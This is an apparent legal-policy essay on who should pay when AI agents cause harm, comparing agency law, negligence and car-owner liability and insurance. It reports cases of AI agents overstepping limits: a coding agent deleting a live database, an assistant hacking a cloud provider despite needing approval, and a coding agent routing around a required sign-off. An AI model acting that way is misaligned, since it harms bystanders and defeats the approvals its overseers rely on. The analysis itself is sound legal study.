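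Negligence is harder, because it means falling short of a standard, and there is none for AI agents. One option is to compare an AI system's error rate with that of human professionals. But Ramakrishnan argues that if nearly all doctors used the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate would be the profession's error rate, so the model could never be negligent, however often it was wrong. And there is no human profession to compare with a general assistant that runs a house and burns it down. The assistant could be compared with other AI systems, but he finds no principled way to choose between those with the same design, those doing the same task, and those with the same computing power.

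The baseline problem is serious for diagnoses and advice, but it matters less for the acts that tethering is supposed to prevent. Breaking into a booking system or emptying a stranger's account resembles an intentional wrong, and an employee who wiped a live database against instructions would be careless by any standard.

Another reason Ramakrishnan prefers vicarious liability to negligence is that negligence law mostly protects people against injury and property damage. It generally gives no claim for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without either, unless the two sides had a special relationship. In his example, a parrot trained by a famous stock trader escapes and says plausible things about the market, and a listener who trades on its tips loses money. She cannot sue the trader, even if he could have foreseen all of this. The ordinary rules would likewise protect an AI developer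 whose carelessly tested agent defrauds somebody, a gap Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole".

The stranger affected by the gym agent may also have fallen into this gap, since he lost only a place in a queue. Much of the gap would close if employers were liable for an AI agent's intentional wrongs as they are for a human's.

Ramakrishnan would still rather extend negligence law. He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a human did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the danger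 because of the employee's past behaviour.

One of his reasons for preferring a negligence rule concerns attribution. Suppose a developer wants to keep people from misusing a dangerous capability. It can train the model to refuse when a user seems malicious, or it can make users prove who they are and then let the model help them freely. The identity check may prevent as much misuse or more. But if the developer is vicariously liable for the model's own negligence, it has some reason to prefer the training, because refusing suspicious requests makes the model's conduct look careful and an identity check does not. Judging the agent's conduct can thus lead developers to spend less on finding out who is using it. Under a negligence rule, the court would ask whether the company's precautions as a whole were reasonable, and the identity check would count.

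### Whether a principal can use its control

Holding a principal liable for an agent's unauthorised acts is pointless if the principal cannot prevent them. As the last section described, an employer's usual methods lose force when the employee is software. *Governing AI Agents* is more pessimistic, because it finds problems with the obvious remedies too. One remedy is to build agents that care about money, so that fines and bonuses work on them. The paper quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's reply that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control, because an agent with its own money at stake may favour itself over its principal. Similarly, an agent built to value its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

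The article adds that incentives often target the wrong fault, since AI agents frequently fail because they cannot do a task rather than because they are disloyal. That describes a customer-service bot that invents a policy, but not the gym agent, which was, if anything, too good at its task.

People use AI agents because they are fast, work on a large scale and may outperform people, but these qualities also make the agents hard for people to supervise. According to the article, using other AI agents as monitors is promising but dangerous, because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they check and people may trust the arrangement too much.

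All this amounts to a claim that control is expensive, and liability gives a company an incentive to pay for control only while it costs less than the harm it prevents.

### Less control, less liability

The independent-contractor rule creates a worse problem than cost because, as Sykes warned, a principal may escape liability by agreeing not to control its agent. A company that left its AI agent uncontrolled would resemble a plumber's customer, who is generally not liable for the plumber's negligence. *Governing AI Agents* quotes Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

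To see how large the effect could be, suppose courts treat the tethered agent as an employee, so the company pays for all the harm it does, and the untethered agent as an independent contractor.

| Rule | Yearly bill if the company tethers | Yearly bill if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $4,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Liability only where the company has control | $14,000 | $0 |

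Making liability depend on control discourages tethering more than having no liability does, because it raises what the company saves by leaving the agent untethered from $4,000 to $14,000.

Liability for careless supervision would solve part of the problem, because the stranger could argue that leaving the agent loose was itself negligent. But it may not be enough to make the company tether the agent. If courts made the careless company pay only for the accidents that a tether would have prevented, it would pay $10,000, less than the $14,000 it would pay as a careful employer. Even a company that expected to lose every such case would then leave the agent loose.

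Franchise cases show how courts apply a control test to a business that chooses which parts of another business to control. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), an employee of a franchised Arby's restaurant, a prisoner on work release, walked off the job and shot two people, killing one. The plaintiffs argued that the restaurant had supervised him carelessly and that Arby's was liable for this. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Arby's was not liable because it did not control how the restaurant supervised its staff. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a franchisee's employee accused her supervisor of sexual harassment. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Domino's was not liable. Domino's set detailed standards for running the restaurants but left hiring, discipline and dismissal to the franchisee.

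Both companies kept the control they needed to protect their brand and avoided the kinds that would have made them liable. The operator of an AI agent could similarly dictate how the agent writes to customers but leave open how it gets its results. The courts adopted their rule because a franchisor has to police its standards and should not become the employer of its franchisees' staff by doing so. We can't tell from the cases how many firms loosened their control because of the rule and how many had little interest in running other people's restaurants. For AI agents there is no evidence either way yet, but an operator can loosen control by changing settings, whereas a franchisor has to reorganise a business.

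The simplest fix is to ask what the principal could have controlled, as Sykes proposed for employers. *Governing AI Agents* develops a similar test for everyone involved in an AI agent, which would consider each party's ability to prevent the harm, including its access to safety tests and its power to change the agent, and its resources to remedy the harm. A company that could have bought the tether would then be liable whether or not it bought one. The article also quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's principle that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

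Another proposed fix is to change who must prove what. Cheong and colleagues think employer liability has a flawed test but a sound idea behind it, which is to put liability on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. They suggest strict liability for defined categories of harm, and presumptions against defendants who hold the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear a negligence case without further proof of carelessness whenever an AI system does something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime. This would also reward principals for keeping records.

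Strict liability that ignores control would put the company back in the middle row of the table, where the tether saves it $6,000 a year. Records that the company supervised the agent could not hurt it, because they could no longer make it count as an employer. A court would still need some other fact to connect the agent with the company, such as that the company launched the agent, paid for it or registered it as its own.

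## Vehicle owners as a model: liability, number plates and compulsory insurance

Liability for a car accident often depends on who owns the car. An owner who lends a car gives someone else a dangerous machine and can no longer steer it, which is roughly the position of a principal who has started an AI agent. Several legal systems make the owner pay if the borrower hurts someone, regardless of whether the owner was at fault or had any control at the time.

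### Who pays for a borrowed car

Under the older common law, an owner who merely let someone else drive was not liable for that driver's accidents. New York changed this by statute in 1924 because the old rule was harsh, according to the New York Appellate Digest, a summary of court rulings. Section 388 of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, now makes owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their express or implied permission, even if the trip has nothing to do with the owner's business.

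Florida's highest court made the change in 1920, when it held a company liable for an injury caused by an employee who had driven negligently while using a company car for a personal errand. The court reasoned that anyone who lets another person use a peculiarly dangerous machine on public roads is liable for that person's negligence, a rule known as the dangerous instrumentality doctrine. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's decision in *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), no other state now uses this doctrine to hold car owners liable.

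Courts in some other American states have a narrower rule, the family purpose doctrine. If someone provides a car for the household's general use and a family member drives it negligently, the provider is liable. The courts treat the driver as the provider's agent, on the theory that serving the family's convenience is the provider's business.

Germany goes furthest in holding people liable for the cars they keep. Under section 7 of its *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper of a car (roughly, the person who runs it at his own expense) must pay for harm that occurs while the car is in operation, even if nobody drove badly. The only general excuse is force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have prevented. The driver must also pay, unless he was not at fault.

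| Rule | Who pays | For whose driving | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 388 | The owner | Anyone driving negligently with the owner's permission | None in the section |
| Florida, dangerous instrumentality | Usually the owner | Anyone driving negligently with the owner's consent | For private owners, $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per accident and $50,000 for property, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the driver has little or no insurance |
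| Family purpose doctrine | Whoever provides the family car | A family member driving negligently | None in the doctrine |
| Germany, section 7 (as of July 2021) | The keeper | Anyone the keeper lets drive, negligent or not | €5 million for death and injury and €1 million for property per accident, both doubled if the car was driving itself |

The limits can leave most of a loss with the victim. In January 2015 Kyle Lambert, aged 21, drove his father's car into a motorcyclist, Bruce Emerson, who was left quadriplegic. After deductions, the judgment came to $18.9 million. Lambert owed all of it, but his father's liability as the owner was limited to $600,000. The trial court also held the mother liable for the full amount, because she was the car's main driver and had told her son he could take it. The Supreme Court of Florida disagreed, partly because holding her liable would have bypassed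 the limit on the owner's liability.

A limit on liability weakens the incentive to take care only if it is low enough. In the invented example, a tether costs $4,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 accident by one percentage point, so the company buys the tether as long as it could owe more than $400,000 for an accident. It would still buy the tether with a limit of $600,000, but not with a limit of $300,000.

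### Ownership instead of control

Owner liability avoids several of the difficulties that arise when courts treat an AI agent as an employee. One is deciding whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. In the Florida case of 1920, the employee was on an errand of his own, so the company would not have been liable as an employer, but it was liable as the owner. An owner is also still liable when the driver breaks the owner's instructions. In 1959 a rental company pointed out that its customer had agreed in the contract to be the only driver, but the court held the company liable because it had consented to the use of the car "beyond his own immediate control". A principal who starts an AI agent gives much the same consent, so under this rule PocketOS's instruction not to run destructive commands would not excuse the company if the agent had harmed a stranger.

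Owners also cannot escape liability by giving up control. In 2014 the same court considered a man who had divorced his wife but never taken his name off the title to their car. He had no access to it, and about two years later she hit a pedestrian while driving drunk. The court ruled that he could be liable because he kept the legal right to sell the car or take possession of it, even if he never used that right. In another case, from 2000, a father who had a general right to control his daughter's car but no share in its ownership was not liable. Under this approach, a company that left its AI agent uncontrolled would not escape liability as long as the agent was registered in its name. The company would also have a reason to shut down agents that it no longer used. Control still matters in some cases, since an owner is not liable for what a mechanic does with the car during repairs.

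New York courts also help victims by presuming that the driver had the owner's permission. The owner's word alone does not rebut this presumption, even if no other witness contradicts him, according to the New York Appellate Digest. Under a similar presumption for AI agents, a principal who claimed that someone else had launched its agent would need logs or other records to prove it.

The American rules still require proof that the driver was negligent, which again raises the problem of deciding when software is negligent. The German rule does not require this proof, so it is the better model for AI agents. But both the German and the New York statutes cover only death, injury and damage to property. The stranger who lost his place in the gym class would have no claim under either, and a court might have to decide whether a deleted database counts as damaged property.

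Owners who know they will have to pay have a reason to be careful about whom they lend to. *Updating NY statute and restoring liability protection for vehicle owners* (PropertyCasualty360, 2022), an article in the insurance trade press, describes this as the purpose of section 388. Florida's judges have emphasised a different reason, which is that the person who entrusts the car to another is best placed to make sure there is money to pay for the damage. For an AI agent's principal, the first is a reason to choose and limit the agent carefully, but an insurance policy could satisfy the second.

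### What plates and insurance add

Liability works for cars because the law also requires each car to be insured and to carry a number plate that ties it to a registered person.

Without plates, enforcing an owner's liability would depend on the driver stopping after the accident or a witness recognizing him. A plate lets a pedestrian who sees the car for three seconds find its owner, but it doesn't make the owner liable. New York required owners to mark their cars from 1901, yet for more than twenty years a victim could trace a borrowed car to an owner who was not liable for the accident. An identifier for AI agents would have the same weakness if no rule made the person it names liable.

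Without insurance, many victims would win judgments that nobody could pay. In 1920, when drivers did not have to insure themselves, the Florida court extended liability to owners partly because a claim against the driver alone would usually be worthless. Compulsory insurance now helps victims get paid, but the required cover can be low. Under the Florida Senate's *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024), the standard proof that a driver can pay for injuries is $10,000 for one person and $20,000 for one crash. Emerson's judgment was more than nine hundred times the larger figure. In New York, any policy issued to an owner must cover the liability that section 388 creates. Germany has a separate act on compulsory insurance for vehicle keepers, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965).

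Insurance in turn depends on registration, because the state needs an occasion to check that owners have a policy. The best evidence is in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2004. It uses yearly data on the fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most states were making insurance compulsory. It controls for lasting differences between states, changes that affected all states in the same year, and factors such as income, unemployment and crime. Where accident victims could still sue in the ordinary way, compulsory insurance lowered the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. In states that also checked for insurance when people registered their cars, the share fell by another 1.7 points. Checking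 after an accident had no statistically significant effect.

Even so, many people drove without insurance. In 1997, when 45 states required it, estimates of the uninsured share ranged from 4% in Maine to 30% in Colorado and South Carolina. A duty to insure AI agents would be harder to enforce, since no office registers them.

### Traffic deaths when drivers pay less

Insurance also weakens the incentive that liability creates, because people who know that an insurer will pay have less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. It is hard to measure because insurance may cause accidents, but a rise in accidents may also lead people to buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked only at changes in insurance that resulted from the new laws. They estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raises traffic deaths by about 2%.

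This estimate is less solid than it looks because it is roughly the laws' effect on deaths divided by their effect on the share of uninsured drivers, and the effect on deaths is unclear. Across the whole period, deaths fell slightly after states made insurance compulsory, and within four years of the change they rose slightly, but neither result was statistically significant. When the model included the methods of enforcement, the laws raised deaths and enforcement lowered them. One reason may be that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful once it was illegal. A later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, *On the road again*, finds higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of insurance, which is consistent with the 2% estimate.

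The evidence on liability itself comes from states that reduced it. Sixteen states had adopted "no-fault" systems by 1975. Under these systems, drivers claim for their injuries from their own insurer, whoever caused the accident, and can sue the other driver only if their case passes a seriousness threshold. This is close to having insurance and plates without liability. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, NBER's summary of the working paper, gives about 10%, but the paper's abstract gives about 6%.

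A 1982 study found that no-fault rules increased deaths, a reanalysis with more years of data found the opposite, and two other studies found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia attribute this disagreement partly to states usually adopting no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together, so the earlier studies measured the effects of both at once. They compared states that had no-fault rules with states that had only compulsory insurance. This is reasonable, but it leaves a smaller and less representative set of states.

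The 6% is close to the median fall of 6.4% in alcohol-related deaths in the studies of bars' liability, and both findings support the idea that people cause more harm when they expect to pay less for it. But no-fault rules changed what drivers owed for their own driving. The research doesn't show whether owners lend their cars more carefully when they are liable for the borrower, a decision closer to the one an AI agent's principal has to make.

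### How rental companies escaped

Owner liability cost rental companies more than anyone else because they lend cars to strangers. Florida's courts had held them liable since 1947. In 1986 the state's legislature exempted firms that lease cars for a year or longer, provided the customer had enough insurance. In 1999 it limited the liability of firms that rent cars for shorter periods and of private owners who lend theirs. A 2000 bill, the Florida Senate's *House Bill 0281*, proposed to declare that a car is not a dangerous instrumentality and to end the liability of owners and lessors.

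That bill did not become law, but in 2005 Congress gave the rental companies most of what they wanted. The Graves Amendment forbids states to hold a company that rents or leases out vehicles liable merely because it owns them. The company is still liable for its own negligence, for example if it rents out a car with bad brakes. In New York, the amendment removed rental companies' liability for their customers' driving, which had been unlimited under section 388.

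Private owners got less protection. Kyle Lambert's father still owed $600,000 in 2023, and an owner in New York still has no limit on liability. This is probably because a private owner rarely faces such a claim, while a company with thousands of cars faces many every year and has good reason to pay for lobbyists. However, Florida's limits do not protect businesses that use vehicles in their own commercial activity, so a firm with its own delivery vans can owe the full amount.

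The exemption has some justification. A rental company has little control over how its customer drives, and it has checked his licence and kept a copy of his details, so the victim can find him. Companies that supply AI agents to the public will probably make the same argument, since they too have many customers, who give the agents their tasks. Their case is weaker because an operator can usually record what its agents do, change their permissions and stop them remotely, which gives it far more control over an agent than a rental company has over a rented car. Exempting operators would remove the incentive to control agents from the companies best able to do so.

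### When nobody is driving

Self-driving cars raise the question of who should be responsible when the person in the car cannot influence the accident. The United Kingdom has reversed its usual rule. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a paper from the European technology-policy think tank Interface, describes two statutes. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer pays the victim quickly and can then reclaim the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge", the person in the vehicle who could take over the driving, from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and moves criminal responsibility to the company behind the system. It also requires the government to authorise such cars before they go on the road.

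Germany had less to change because the keeper already paid for accidents whoever was driving, and this continued when the driver was a computer. A study of the German reform, *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles* (2018), describes it as mainly preserving the existing combination of strict liability and insurance. Legislators doubled the limits on the keeper's liability and later added rules for cars that need no driver at all. According to the German text on Verkehrslexikon, such a car must have a technical supervisor who can deactivate it. It must also store driving data, which accident victims can use to pursue their claims but must then delete. A driverless car in Germany therefore has a registered keeper, a log and somebody who can stop it, which makes it close to a tethered agent in the sense used here. But the duties to keep a log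 and appoint a supervisor come from regulation, and would apply even if the keeper never expected to pay anyone.

Interface follows the British approach for AI agents. It sorts them into five levels by the range of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. A level 1 agent does a narrow, predefined task, while a level 5 agent pursues open-ended goals with minimal human intervention. Users would generally be liable at the lower levels and developers increasingly at the higher ones. Developers include both the model's makers and the companies that build software around it, and they would often be jointly responsible because a victim can rarely tell which of them made the mistake. The paper is inconsistent about where liability starts to shift. Its summary puts this at level 3, but its main text keeps users liable up to level 3 and moves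 liability away from them at levels 4 and 5.

Users can partly choose an AI agent's level of autonomy through its settings, which makes it difficult to base liability on that level. A car's maker decides how much of the driving the car can do, and in Britain an authority must approve it. The gym user could have made his agent ask before every step, and he could then have been liable for it as a level 3 agent. By leaving it free to act, he would have raised its level and reduced his own liability.

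In the invented example, suppose the tethered agent counts as level 3, so the company pays for all the harm it causes, and the untethered agent counts as level 5. The company's yearly cost with the tether is $14,000. Without the tether, the agent causes $20,000 of expected harm, so the company buys the tether only if it would have to pay for more than 70% of that harm at level 5. If the developer paid half, the company would pay $10,000 and leave the agent untethered.

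Interface recognises that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they believed they were "off the hook", and it would keep some liability on both users and developers. Users would have to take care in choosing and supervising an agent, all the more because no authority has approved it. Interface also expects that if level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to sell agents at level 3 or 4, with built-in control points such as approval for payments. This effect could outweigh the users' temptation to be careless. That could work for a company that hosts its agents and decides which settings customers can change, but it would not work for an open-source program like OpenClaw, whose users can remove the control points.

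Courts would also need a way to measure the level, which Interface calls an open research question. The British model is also unproven. When Interface wrote in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how the new rules affected behaviour.

### How far the comparison holds

Car accidents are easy to notice because cars are physical objects. A pedestrian knows that a car has hit him, roughly when and where, and which police force to call. The victim of an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, or that anything happened. The stranger at the gym might have thought he had cancelled his own reservation by mistake. The agent and its victim may also be in different countries, with different rules about who must pay.

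Drivers can also get hurt in their own accidents, but Cohen and Dehejia's results suggest that this does not make them so careful that liability and insurance hardly matter. The user of an AI agent is in no physical danger and often loses nothing when it harms a stranger, so liability has to provide more of the motive for care than it does for drivers. Liability could therefore have a larger effect on users, but its failure would also do more damage.

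One plate identifies one car, and because cars cannot copy themselves, a person who wants fifty has to buy and register each one. An agent can start copies of itself in seconds and hire agents from other companies, as in the household that Arbel and colleagues imagine. A plate for agents would therefore have to pass automatically to every copy, and a record would have to link each hired agent to the one that hired it. If fifty copies of the untethered agent in the example each caused $20,000 of expected harm a year, their owner would face $1,000,000 a year in expected liability. But permissions are copied along with the agent, so the owner might not have to pay for fifty separate tethers. Liability may therefore work best on large operators, whose expected payments grow with every copy while the cost of control grows more slowly.

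Cars and agents differ most in where they operate. Cars are of little use without public roads, and there the police can stop a car that has no plate. The state can also refuse to register a car until its owner shows proof of insurance. Agents use websites, payment services and cloud computers, most of which belong to private companies. These companies could check agents themselves, for instance by rejecting those without the digital "collars" that Weinstock proposes. Cohen and Dehejia's results suggest that companies should check agents before giving them access, since checks at registration reduced uninsured driving and checks after accidents apparently did not. But a shop that turns away unidentified agents loses their business to shops that accept them, whereas the owner of a car without plates has no such choice of roads. Banks have a stronger reason to check, because they may bear the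 losses from fraud themselves.

Anyone who set up a register of agents would also have to decide whose name to put in it. A car normally has one owner or keeper, who is named in its papers. An AI agent can have a user, an operator and a developer, and none of them holds a title to it that would determine which one to register.

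## Which human should pay: user, operator or developer

Even if a register listed an AI agent's user, operator and developer, a court would still have to decide which of them should pay for harm the agent caused. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. To apply his test to an AI agent, a court would need to know what each of the three can do to the agent.

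### What each party controls

The most detailed list comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body responsible for digital industries. It summarises talks among more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company employees, some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their employers. The list also includes suppliers of tools and platforms, which the table below leaves out.

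| Power | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Chooses the data, trains the model and tests its safety | Tests the finished agent | None |
| Safeguards | Builds limits into the model | Adds access controls, approval steps and logs | Can ask the agent to check before risky steps |
| Permissions | Few, once others run the model | Decides what the agent can read, write or delete | Decides which accounts and documents to hand over |
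| Instructions | States which uses it allows | Writes the agent's standing instructions | Sets the goal and limits of each task |
| Shutdown | Can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to a copy somebody has downloaded | Can pause the agent's work | Can intervene while watching |

The developer knows the model best but often doesn't know what people use it for. The user knows the task but has little control over how the model behaves. A company that sells agents built on its own model has both the developer's and the operator's powers, much as the gym user had both the operator's and the user's.

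### Three kinds of accident

Suppose the gym user had told his agent to get him into the class by any means, including removing other people. He could easily have prevented the harm by leaving out that instruction. The developer could train its model to refuse such requests, and for plainly illegal ones it probably should. But many harmless requests look similar, and every mistaken refusal deprives an innocent customer of help. The user is therefore the person who can most easily prevent harm from a reckless instruction.

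Excessive permissions are usually the operator's responsibility. PocketOS's coding agent could delete live data because its access tokens also worked outside the test environment. Issuing a narrower token would have taken a few minutes, whereas no amount of training can guarantee that a model never misuses a broad one. Responsibility shifts when an ordinary person accepts the software's default settings. IMDA describes OpenClaw as having broad access to the user's device by default. Whoever chose that default could have changed it for everyone, while each user would first have to understand the danger. For agents sold to the general public, IMDA's group suggested judging users by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do.

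Liability is harder to assign when an agent commits a misaligned act that nobody asked for. IMDA's group gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who subscribes to a personal assistant from Company Y. She gives it access to an online document with her card details and tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She then instructs it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud company that stores the document is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into its servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes the personal data of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. According to the agent's written reasoning, it recognised that the hack needed Alice's approval but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

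Alice could have prevented this only by staying up to watch, which would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant. Professional supervisors have the same difficulty. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that in many cases agents work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

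Company Y had better options. It could have tested how reliably the agent followed instructions and made approval a technical barrier instead of a sentence in a prompt. Even a barrier may fail. IMDA's group heard about a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the requirement. The model's developer could have trained it to obey such limits and warned Company Y about its known weaknesses. The cheapest avoider of Alice's accident is therefore the developer, the operator or both together.

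The cheapest avoider may still owe nothing. Under Singapore's negligence law, the cloud company would have to show that its relationship with Company Y was close enough, and a court might refuse to impose on Company Y a duty of care to the whole world. The group also thought the hack might have happened even though everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

### The case for charging whoever runs the agent

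There are still reasons to make the user or operator pay for misaligned acts. They decide whether and how often to run an agent, and they benefit from it. If Alice never pays, she has no reason to keep her assistant away from midnight bookings. Some members of IMDA's group feared that relieving users of liability would make them careless. Some also argued that, since everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who gives one more autonomy accepts the risk. Making operators liable can also influence developers, because a liable operator would pay more for a model that caused fewer accidents.

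Some members of IMDA's group argued, much as Herbosch does, that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not the way it came about. In their example, a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that the agent could cause financial losses. IMDA concedes that the type and manner of harm can be hard to tell apart, and that more general agents may cause types of harm that nobody could have expected.

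The strongest objection concerns people like Alice. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that the behaviour of modern AI systems is partly random, changes as people interact with it, and adapts to new situations. Human and machine contributions to a result then become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them, and legal rules that depend on tracing an act to its human source stop working. The result can be a moral "crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

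The company in the invented example can buy a tether that prevents more harm than it costs. But if Alice can't afford anything that makes an accident less likely, liability won't lead her to tether her agent. She must either pay for accidents or give up the agent. Giving it up may be the right result if the agent does more harm than it is worth to her.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that when reasonable efforts fail to separate human from AI contributions, the law should treat the two as equivalent. In accident law, this means replacing arguments about causation with strict liability for enterprises, or with strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. Strict liability for enterprises would keep the incentive to make agents attributable and controllable, and would direct it at companies, which have more power over agents than an individual like Alice does. A no-fault scheme could weaken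 that incentive. Traffic deaths apparently rose when American states limited lawsuits between drivers under no-fault insurance.

Someone else may have been able to prevent an act that Alice could not. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, points to the developers, meaning the companies that design, build and market AI agents. She calls them "shadow principals" because they keep a persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. This influence is also largely hidden. Lee thinks agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with it, but she would adapt the law's existing tools instead of abandoning them.

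Her argument weakens the comparison between an AI agent's user and the owner of a borrowed car. A car maker has little influence over how an owner's friend drives, but the company behind a hosted agent can change the model during use, and the user may not notice. If a court treats the user as the agent's only principal, the user pays for choices the company made. But since the company's influence is incomplete, her argument doesn't justify holding it liable for a reckless instruction or for permissions somebody else set.

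### Splitting the bill

If both the developer and the company that runs the agent can reduce the danger, the law should give both a reason to do so. Suppose a thousand companies each run an agent like the one in the invented example, all on the same developer's model. The developer can train the model better for $1,000,000 a year, or $1,000 per agent. Suppose better training halves the chance of harm, as a tether does, and the two together cut it to a quarter.

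| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions per agent | Expected harm per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tether only | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Better training only | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The total cost is lowest when the companies tether their agents and the developer improves its training. If the companies pay for all the harm, they buy tethers, but the developer has no reason to improve its training unless customers can recognise a safer model and will pay for it. If the developer pays for all the harm, it improves its training, but the companies don't buy tethers.

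Splitting each loss between the company and the developer in fixed shares doesn't solve this. Once the developer has improved the model, a tether prevents only another $5,000 of expected harm, so a company buys one only if it bears more than 80% of the loss. Once the companies have tethered their agents, better training also prevents $5,000 of expected harm per agent, so the developer pays for it only if it bears more than 20%. No split satisfies both conditions. This follows from Shavell's result, mentioned earlier, that each side would have to bear the whole loss.

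One solution is to make the developer strictly liable for all harm unless the company was careless, in which case the company pays. The company then compares a $4,000 tether with $10,000 of expected damages and buys the tether. The developer still has to pay for harm done by tethered agents, so it also finds the training worthwhile. The reverse would also work in theory, with companies strictly liable unless the developer's training was careless, in which case the developer pays. But a court would find it harder to judge the training than to check whether a company limited its agent's permissions. According to IMDA's paper, nobody can say definitively how many examples a model needs to be "properly" trained.

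Making developers strictly liable works less well for models that anyone can download. Developers of these models can't see who is running a copy or shut it down, so they would pay for accidents at companies they had never dealt with, and they couldn't easily recover the money from the careless ones.

Victims need a simpler rule, because they cannot be expected to work out who in the chain did what. IMDA's group discussed letting victims claim the full amount from any company in a defined set, such as the developer and the operator. Those companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had, in a second dispute known as contribution proceedings. The group also discussed naming one company that pays first and recovers the money from the others, as insurers do under Britain's rules for self-driving cars.

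The traditional version of this idea is joint and several liability. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible for a $1,000,000 loss, the operator 30% and the user 10%. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its share, so if the user is bankrupt, the victim loses $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from the developer, which must try to recover $300,000 from the operator and $100,000 from the user. The developer bears the risk that one of them can't pay or can't be found.

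This could help keep agents attributable, because a developer that may have to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to find out who they are, require them to limit their agents and cut off those who refuse. The rule can sometimes be unfair, since a party that was 1% at fault may have to pay nearly everything. IMDA's paper also warns that broad strict liability could deter companies from offering agents at all, because the harm may spread widely and unpredictably. It mentions possible limits, such as capping damages or confining strict liability to high-risk uses.

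### How jurors divide the blame

In the United States, juries often decide the percentages, and some jurors may want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) studied what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four written cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

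Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer", meaning the company that supplies it. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, participants learned how the law uses fault to determine payments, and a calculator showed what each party could owe.

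Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had put some fault on the AI system in at least one. They therefore had to reassign the AI system's share in 97 answers. If jurors regarded the AI system as the deployer's responsibility, they should have given the whole share to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 answers (73%), they did not. They gave some of it to only the user in 31 of these, to only the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

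The 73% overstates the effect because it includes jurors who scaled up everybody's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, blame still moved to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Those 26 are about 7% of all usable answers, including answers from jurors who never blamed the AI system, so this shift happens, but not usually.

The shift of responsibility away from the deployer can be large when it occurs. One participant initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was excluded, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If a $1,000,000 loss were divided in those proportions, the deployer would owe $300,000, compared with $550,000 if it had taken over the AI system's share. The company in the invented example buys a tether only if it could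 owe more than $400,000 for an accident, so repeated verdicts like this would remove its reason to buy one.

Another participant put 65% of the fault on an AI system that had deleted data without checking with anyone, and none on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". If many jurors thought like this, a company could reduce its liability by staying out of its agent's decisions. One answer doesn't show how common the view is.

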